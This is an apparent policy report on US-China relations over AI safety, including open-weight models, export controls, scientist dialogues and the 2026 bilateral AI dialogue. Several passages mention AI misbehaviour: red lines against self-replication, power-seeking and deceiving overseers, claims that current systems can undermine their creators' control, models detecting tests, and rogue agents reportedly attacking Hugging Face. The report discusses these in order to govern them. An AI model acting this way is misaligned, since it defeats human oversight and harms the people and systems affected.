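Sheehan and Singer's evidence that Chinese texts increasingly address the dangers that worry Western researchers is a good but limited reply. A company can train the same model to avoid discussing Taiwan and to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. A government that insists on controlling what machines write also has a strong reason to fear machines that nobody controls. Thorbecke sees Xi's interest in order as a narrow opening for cooperation. Chinese diplomats would add that each country may regulate AI according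 to its "national conditions".

The reply is weaker when other countries adopt Chinese rules along with Chinese technology. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom the Jamestown Foundation quotes, welcomes the prospect that countries using China's open models will "naturally accept" its technical standards and governance norms. Colville still thinks scientists on both sides are right to seek talks about catastrophic risk, and argues for cooperating on particular dangers without endorsing everything that Beijing calls *anquan*.

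### Open-weight models

China's interests and public safety may conflict most sharply over open-weight models. Chinese companies make most of the capable ones. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

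The Chinese case for open release starts with China's shortage of computing power. The Jamestown Foundation reports that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power. If a company publishes its weights, developers elsewhere can improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. According to Tech Policy Press, companies with few chips struggle to serve users while training their next model.

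Gu Lingyun, a scholar in Beijing, gives a political reason. A foreign owner can cut off a closed model at any time, but a ministry or bank that holds the weights can run the model offline on secret data. Zhipu's Li Zixuan has a commercial reason: Americans won't trust a service run by a Chinese company but may use a model they can run themselves.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told the Jamestown Foundation that the danger was small. The engineer argued that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which does, already has better models. This is reassuring about the American government but less so about criminals, who can rent computers and may be able to find a serious software flaw without running a model on a large scale. The argument will also weaken as smaller models improve.

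Other Chinese scholars want limits. Gu himself worries that neither developers nor regulators can trace the modified copies. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, would ban companies from publishing weights that could help someone synthesise biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Companies would register basic models with the government, submit frontier models to security assessment and export controls, and in principle not release the models most important to national security.

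Keeping a model closed doesn't prove that a lab is cautious either. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot's researchers favoured open release, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

### The export controls of autumn 2026

*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts were already warning in July 2026 that Beijing might change course. Officials had discussed strong measures with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, including limits on foreign access to unreleased models. The Trivium China Podcast mentions possible limits on sending training data and model weights abroad.

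The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was milder. It would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI, and the public had until 15 November to comment. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of publication, under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce ministry's announcement. In an accompanying interview, the ministry's spokesperson explained how the controls would work:

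| Export | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Banned |
| Technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Installing a restricted model abroad for local use | Controlled, with automatic licences for lower-risk cases such as the company's own cloud |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, usually granted on filing |
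| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Exempt |
| Access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Exempt |

The controls would therefore not restrict most open-weight releases. They can't restrict models whose weights are already public, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). But some releases would need a licence, even if officials grant it automatically for now. If the government later wanted to stop a dangerous release, it could withdraw the automatic licence, which would be easier than creating a new system.

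The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors could obtain AI that writes malicious code, and promised to keep AI under human control. The exemption for online access is compatible with this concern, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can still monitor users and cut them off.

The draft export controls also serve China's commercial interests. They cover solar panel manufacturing, and analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) defended them as a way to keep core technologies in the country. Export controls don't prevent criminal misuse or accidents inside China. A government concerned mainly about catastrophe would want the same limits at home, so the draft is only weak evidence that the concern is sincere.

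### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Two days later Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry issued a rebuke, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

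Three of China's rivals had just offered to slow down, which is what Beijing would have wanted if it talked about safety mainly to hold them back. It could have welcomed the proposal and carried on as before, but it rejected it. This is evidence against the idea that slowing America was its main aim, though not against the idea that China wants standing or chips.

Beijing may also have been objecting to the terms of Amodei's call for an AI slowdown. In his essay, he asked Washington to maintain its limits on chip sales and called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

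Gao Wen's later remarks are harder to explain as a dispute over terms. Gao, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, had warned Party readers that AI could lead to human extinction. Three years later, at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, he said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another".

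Gao may have changed his mind, but he could also fear extinction and oppose a slowdown at the same time. He wants regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that experts at the forum wanted safety measures and global cooperation alongside continued innovation. The two views are compatible for someone who believes that engineers can make AI safe as they build it. That position depends on safety research keeping pace, and even the Chinese researchers who like Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line admit that it has not.

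### The same test for Americans

The US government looks much like China's when judged this way. In September 2026, reporters asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. According to Chen, who cites Reuters, Trump replied that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way.

Washington has acted more forcefully than its president's words suggest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on advanced Anthropic models and authorised their release to specific trusted partners. The legal grounds were national security and the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American company lost business as a result, but the controls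 also served the US in its rivalry with China. If that kind of benefit is a reason to discount Beijing's export controls as evidence of sincere concern, it is also a reason to discount Washington's.

American companies have mixed motives too. Amodei's call for a slowdown came from a leading company and was paired with limits on its Chinese competitors, so a reader in Beijing had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause, though they let METR examine their internal models and publish an alarming result. No Chinese developer is known to have given an independent evaluator comparable access.

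## What contact have safety researchers had with Chinese institutions?

Chinese and Western computer scientists met five times between 2023 and 2026 to discuss how AI could cause a catastrophe, and issued a joint statement each time. They have also worked together on several international reports, and security specialists have held a separate dialogue about military AI since 2019. Most of this contact involves a few dozen people, and AI companies have played only a small part.

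### Early caution

In 2017 and 2018 Western safety organisations were unsure whether to approach a Chinese audience. Many of their staff and donors came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued for holding back in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). He had lived in China for almost a year, joined a retreat in Hong Kong and overseen funding for a full-time researcher to help Western organisations learn about the country. These experiences left him very cautious about translating the movement's writings into Chinese.

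Todd's main fear was "lock in". A clumsy introduction could damage everything that came after it, because websites and articles stay online for years and first impressions are hard to change. He thought the risk was especially high in China because the government might censor the message. If Western donors had paid for AI safety groups there, officials could easily have seen this as a foreign attempt to slow the country down, and might have turned against the whole subject.

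The later forum post *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* still advises against broad outreach, although it reports that supporters had helped to get two books on catastrophic risk translated, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

A few people focused on expertise instead. Todd and Brian Tse wrote a guide to coordination between China and the West, which 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* dates to 2018. Tse was also a policy affiliate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he gave a talk on practical ways the two sides could cooperate. Around 2020 he founded Concordia AI in Beijing. A group based there could choose its own wording in Chinese and get to know officials over years, which addressed much of Todd's worry.

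### Brookings and Tsinghua

Security specialists were less hesitant. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general, was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, chaired the Tsinghua centre. In a joint essay for *Noema* magazine in December 2020, they described discussions about which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons.

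People with such careers can get their governments to listen, but most of them did not build AI models. Their subject was also narrower than the one that worried Andrew Yao. A missile system that picks the wrong target is a military accident, and armies have long experience with those. Fu Ying also later joined the scientists' meetings.

### The IDAIS meetings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought the computer scientists together. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, founded the series with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Yao, Russell and Bengio have signed every statement, and Zhang has signed all but the Venice one. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, now organises the meetings. The figures in this table come from the signatories' affiliations in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

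| Meeting | Signatories working in China | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | 4 of 19 | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 of 24 | Five red lines, with access to world markets as the incentive |
| Venice, September 2024 | 11 of 31 | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
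| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 of 32 | Mandatory safety testing, verifiable red lines, AI that is safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others | Joint action by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The first statement came out the day before Britain's Bletchley Park summit opened. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text. The signatories believed that AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to monitor large data centres, define red lines, and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with every copy. They did not say what the red lines should be or how anyone could shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

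In Beijing they supplied the list. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

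A tester can check whether a model copies itself, but "unduly" and "substantially" are harder to assess because two governments could disagree about the same test result. Under the proposed enforcement scheme, an international audit would decide whether a country's rules met global standards, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed this text, which repeated the call for developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither company is known to have spent close to that share. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the red lines on the second day to senior Chinese officials and to executives including Kai-Fu Lee. The organisers wrote that the officials "expressed enthusiasm",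 but did not name them. Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous signatory, may not have attended in person, since Concordia AI believed that he first visited China in July 2025.

The Venice meeting was about enforcement, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains. It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the most carefully worked out of the early statements. The statement proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A developer would need to do only limited testing unless its model crossed these thresholds, in which case it would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States would also fund research into how to check each other's claims.

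In Venice, the scientists dropped the demand for a third of research budgets and asked instead for international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. They also asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The president of the Carnegie Endowment and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, both signed.

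At the Shanghai meeting, the scientists wrote that "some AI systems today" had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, whereas earlier they had placed the danger mainly in the future. Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at CAICT, which had no one on the earlier lists of signatories. Yet CAICT's report four months later ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. The two positions are compatible, since a researcher can accept the test results and still expect the worst outcome to be far off, but they show that employees' signatures don't establish their institution's view. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory helped to host the meeting, attended but is not listed as a signatory.

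In London the scientists turned to the risk of criminals and terrorists misusing AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could before. They expected biological misuse to follow, and saw the spread of cyberattack abilities as a warning about both biological risks and loss of control.

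The signatories' time horizon therefore shrank from decades to months over three years. The London demand is also easier for Beijing and Washington to accept, because its main adversary is a third party and neither government has to admit that its own companies are the problem. The earlier statements asked for more, including outside approval before a developer trained or released its most capable models.

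### International reports and joint papers

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. For the first full edition, in January 2025, Zeng Yi sat on the panel of experts nominated by governments, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was among the writers. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the second edition the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. The report does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for scientists from rival countries to put their names to it.

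The Singapore Consensus recommends what AI safety researchers should study next. Singapore brought scientists together to draft the first version in April 2025 and a second in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members work in China: Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Tse.

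The 2025 version had three parts, on assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version adds a fourth, on helping society withstand failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker. They also include a way to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so thoroughly that users can't easily train it back in, which matters particularly to Chinese developers. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs, and compares the rules in China, the United States, Singapore and the EU. All the contributors took part as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers to anything.

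Zeng Yi and Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had written together about cross-cultural cooperation in 2020, led a report for the 2025 World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues propose a system centred on the United Nations. Experts would handle routine risks, and the most serious risks would go to ministers or national leaders. In an emergency, countries would follow agreed procedures for suspending experiments, halting a model's deployment or freezing financial flows. The proposals draw on existing treaties, including one that requires states to give early notice of a nuclear accident.

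Concordia AI noted that the report paid far more attention to frontier risks than the conference's earlier publications had, and thought it might influence the CAC. The report is less of a joint product than its leadership suggests, since everyone in the writing group worked for a Chinese institution or for the conference, and most of the other contributors were Chinese. It criticises export controls and uses one of Xi's favourite phrases, "community with a shared future for humankind". A foreign academic who helps lead such a project brings ideas about emergency shutdowns to the attention of China's main AI regulator, but in return lends his name to some of Beijing's diplomatic positions.

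Joint technical papers are less visible but closer to ordinary science. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, led by Peking University in 2023, had co-authors in Britain and the United States as well as China. Tse and his colleague Duan Yawen contributed to a later Peking University paper on AI deception. The best-known joint publication, the 2024 *Science* article that Yao and Xue wrote with Bengio, Hinton and others, was mainly a call for action and reported no new experiments.

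### Shanghai in July

WAIC has become the main place where the two communities meet in person. In July 2025 Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. He later met a vice minister of science and technology. According to Concordia AI, the official summaries don't reveal which risks they discussed. The same week, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Participants could use what they heard but not say who said it.

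The 2026 conference had 432 foreign guest speakers, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Concordia AI held a forum there on frontier and agentic AI safety. It lists Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill among the speakers, and open-weight models and recursive self-improvement among the subjects. Bengio and Zhou had also spoken at Concordia AI's forum two years earlier, as had Gao Wen and Zeng Yi. Returning speakers can build on earlier conversations, though a forum that relies on them may reach few people who aren't already convinced.

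Tsinghua's governance institute held its own forum the same week for more than 300 people, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). Tse told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, the concern that had dominated the London meeting.

### Contact between companies

Western AI companies have mostly met Chinese academics rather than their Chinese competitors. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere had twice sent people to Geneva in 2023 to meet experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. A March 2024 news report, reposted by Today in the Markets, also mentions closed-door meetings between leading AI companies and Chinese experts.

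Staff from Western and Chinese AI developers do take part in the same events when third parties organise them. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of Zhipu both signed the Venice statement, and Bowman signed the Shanghai one alongside a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. The 2026 Singapore contributors include people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No one from DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose models have worried foreign governments most, is on that list or on the lists from the first four IDAIS meetings.

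There is no public record of a Chinese and a Western developer testing each other's unreleased models or regularly exchanging reports of dangerous behaviour. Such cooperation is difficult even within one country. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Relations between American and Chinese companies are worse. American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership. An American developer can at least download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking permission.

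### Practical obstacles

American visa rules keep some Chinese researchers out of the country. In May 2020 President Trump suspended entry for many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The rule depends heavily on where someone has studied or worked, so it can exclude a person who only wants to make AI safer. None of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States. Singapore is easier to enter because Chinese citizens have been able to visit for 30 days without a visa since February 2024.

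Chinese authorities have also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Senior academics seem to have more freedom, since Yao went to London in 2026. Younger engineers at AI companies, who know most about how the newest models behave, may be the hardest to meet.

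Export controls can prevent researchers from using the models they study. In June 2026, Washington placed controls on Anthropic's models that blocked "foreign nationals" from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. On its face, that rule would stop a Chinese or British scientist in California from testing the models' safeguards. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

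Research-security rules require American scientists to disclose foreign posts and funding, and a mistake can be ruinous. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with concealing ties to China from a government funder. They dropped the case a year later. Chen did not work on AI, but a young safety researcher could reasonably conclude that writing a paper with a Chinese laboratory isn't worth the trouble.

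Foreign foundations find it hard to fund safety work in China. Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign nonprofit must register with the police and find an approved Chinese sponsor to operate on the mainland, or arrange each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. A Californian foundation can therefore support a new three-person safety group in London far more easily than one in Shanghai. Even without the law, a Chinese group that depended on American grants would struggle to persuade officials that its advice was independent.

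Translation causes problems even between people who agree. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie video game *Resident Evil*. The first IDAIS statement avoids that phrase, but its English and Chinese versions still differ. AI "may pose" an existential risk in the English version but "will" (将) pose one in the Chinese. The English also requires developers to demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", while the Chinese requires the regulators' approval (批准). The Brookings–Tsinghua participants thought the problem serious enough to draw up a shared glossary of AI terms.

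Chinese readers have done more than Western ones to overcome the barrier. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found more than 20 Chinese articles about "AI 2027", a scenario of a race to superintelligence, and more than 20 about Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology". It estimates that coverage of Amodei's essay probably reached over a million readers.

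## What have official talks with China produced?

The American and Chinese governments have made two specific agreements about AI. In November 2024 they affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither agreement limits the models that either country builds. By mid-November 2026 the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident.

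### From Bletchley to Lima

China's first international commitment on frontier AI was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which it signed with the United States, the European Union and more than 20 other countries. The signatories recognised that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to cooperate but accepted no specific duties. Later summits produced less agreement. China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain refused.

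Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two sides' accounts of the meeting. The Americans called it "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but they issued no joint statement and announced no project. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI sector, including chip controls.

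The makeup of the delegations helps explain why the talks produced so little. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese delegation included the science ministry, the planning agency, the industry ministry and the CAC, so the impression that China sent only diplomats is wrong. But it was led by the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, whose officials were responsible for relations with America, not for AI. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing treated the talks much as it had treated earlier climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship.

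At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time leaders of the two countries had formally done so. The commitment probably required little change from either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine order a nuclear strike. It also covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still analyse satellite images, warn of an incoming missile or recommend a target, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have nothing else to go on. The two governments did not agree on any way to check each other's compliance.

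### The gap and the return to talks

The governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026. After President Trump took office in January 2025, AI came up between them mainly in disputes over chips and computing power.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published on 17 May, lists 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm products and the reopening of China to American beef, but doesn't mention AI. But Concordia AI reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the coming talks on AI "protocols" one of the trip's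 three most important achievements.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that "we want to have some", but also said it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have helped bring the two sides back to talks. Bessent told CNBC during the visit that Mythos had been a "step function jump" in ability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He added that the two countries would work out best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank, had published an essay on 13 May that cited Mythos as an example of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. CICIR is widely understood to belong to the Ministry of State Security, whose minister named Mythos as a threat to China's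 infrastructure four months later.

So people close to power in both capitals were thinking about Mythos that week. Bessent was worried about criminals and terrorists getting hold of such a model, while Chinese security officials had to worry about the Americans who already had it. Neither government has said that Mythos caused the talks, and the two presidents had other reasons to want an agreement. They expected to meet as many as four times in 2026, and they would need results to announce at each meeting.

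Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and analysts thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after 28 countries joined its AI partnership in July. Bessent, by contrast, said the two countries could talk because the United States was the "undisputed leader" and China was substantially behind. Each government could therefore tell its public that the other had agreed to talk out of weakness, which may have made it easier for both to take part.

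Bessent had expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they started after about eighteen. In July Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that he would lead the American delegation in September and that nobody had yet settled the agenda or the participants. On 20 September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. The official Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on the AI talks, which says the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

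### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the agreement. Each government published its own summary on 26 September. The American wording below comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

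| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | The next "exchange", "by November 2026" | The "next round", in November |
| Warning line | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI-related incidents" |

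The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". When a reporter asked about it, China's foreign ministry said it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (尊重美方的提法). The ministry did not say that Xi had agreed, and it still used "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) in the same answer.

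The difference in wording could cause trouble when officials have to decide what the channel is for, even though Trump evidently means the same technology. "Superintelligence", as researchers usually use the word, would exclude every incident so far, while "AI-related incidents" could include a bank fraud with a cloned voice. Unless the two governments write a common definition, an official who would rather not send a warning can use either text to justify not sending one.

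In the Chinese account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, a subject the White House summary leaves out (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Separately, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. An AI agent that broke into a military network might concern both the AI safety channel and the military one, and the governments haven't explained how they would divide the work.

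### Did the November round take place?

It is not clear that the dialogue has met. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the "competent department", without naming it, according to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site. On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for it.

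Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI "always" under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The account doesn't mention a round of the dialogue. According to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that at least a minimal framework for AI would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't got into definitions. The same day, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

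On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month. A private meeting is possible. The White House could also count the presidents' conversation as the "exchange" it had promised by November, and some reporters had read the phrase that way from the start. That conversation would be harder to describe as a "round" of talks between specialists, which the Chinese wording suggests.

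The next occasion for talks is the G20 summit near Miami in December, where the two presidents expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Washington has asked the G20 to stay out of AI regulation, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Any result on AI is therefore more likely to come from the presidents' meeting than from the summit's joint statement.

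### What Washington wants

Bessent has repeatedly raised the issue of non-state actors. After the New York talks, he said he hoped the two sides could agree on three main risks: AI agents that escape control, non-state actors in general, and non-state actors in cyberspace. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he blamed OpenAI's managers, not "a group of agents", for an incident in which rogue agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also said that laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked.

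By November his agenda had grown. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Both subjects are much closer to what safety researchers ask for than anything the Americans had announced in May, but China's public summary of the agreement listed neither.

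Bessent did not mention that anyone can download China's open-weight models, which makes it hard to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Achieving that American aim would require Beijing to restrain its own companies' releases, but the export rules that China drafted in October would grant open releases an automatic licence.

Other American officials mainly want to keep the talks from growing. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". This doesn't contradict Bessent, because two governments can compare testing methods without creating an authority over either of them. But Kratsios's position rules out the sort of international audit that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024.

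### What Chinese experts propose

Beijing has said less about what it wants. Before the May summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and the need to "check brakes before setting off". State media have been more specific about their objections. A China Daily editorial of 12 November welcomed the dialogue but accused Washington of preaching cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The Chinese delegation had raised the same complaint, about chips, in Geneva.

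Scholars who advise the government have made more detailed proposals, several in the week of Trump's visit. Concordia AI summarised four and noted that none is official policy.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the security centre at Tsinghua University that Fu Ying founded, calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and wants narrow projects where both sides clearly share the risk. She suggests technical exchanges on evaluating models, joint or parallel rehearsals of an AI emergency, work on shared terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. The governments agreed to the incident communication proposal four months later, and Bessent has since put the technical exchanges on his agenda. The rehearsals may be the most useful, because officials would soon find out which questions they haven't answered.

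Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 nuclear statement "horizontally" to Britain, France, Russia and the United Nations, and "vertically" by turning one sentence into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines for AI within those systems. Such an agreement would fill the largest gap in the Lima statement, but it would be very hard to check because the details of nuclear command systems are among both armed forces' most closely guarded secrets.

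Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. Her list of subjects is the longest and includes cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure, nuclear red lines and exchanges on testing methods. But she attaches conditions. She says China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that Washington had written alone, and that security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. She also says poorer countries must have a part in global AI governance, but Kratsios has ruled out that kind of broadening.

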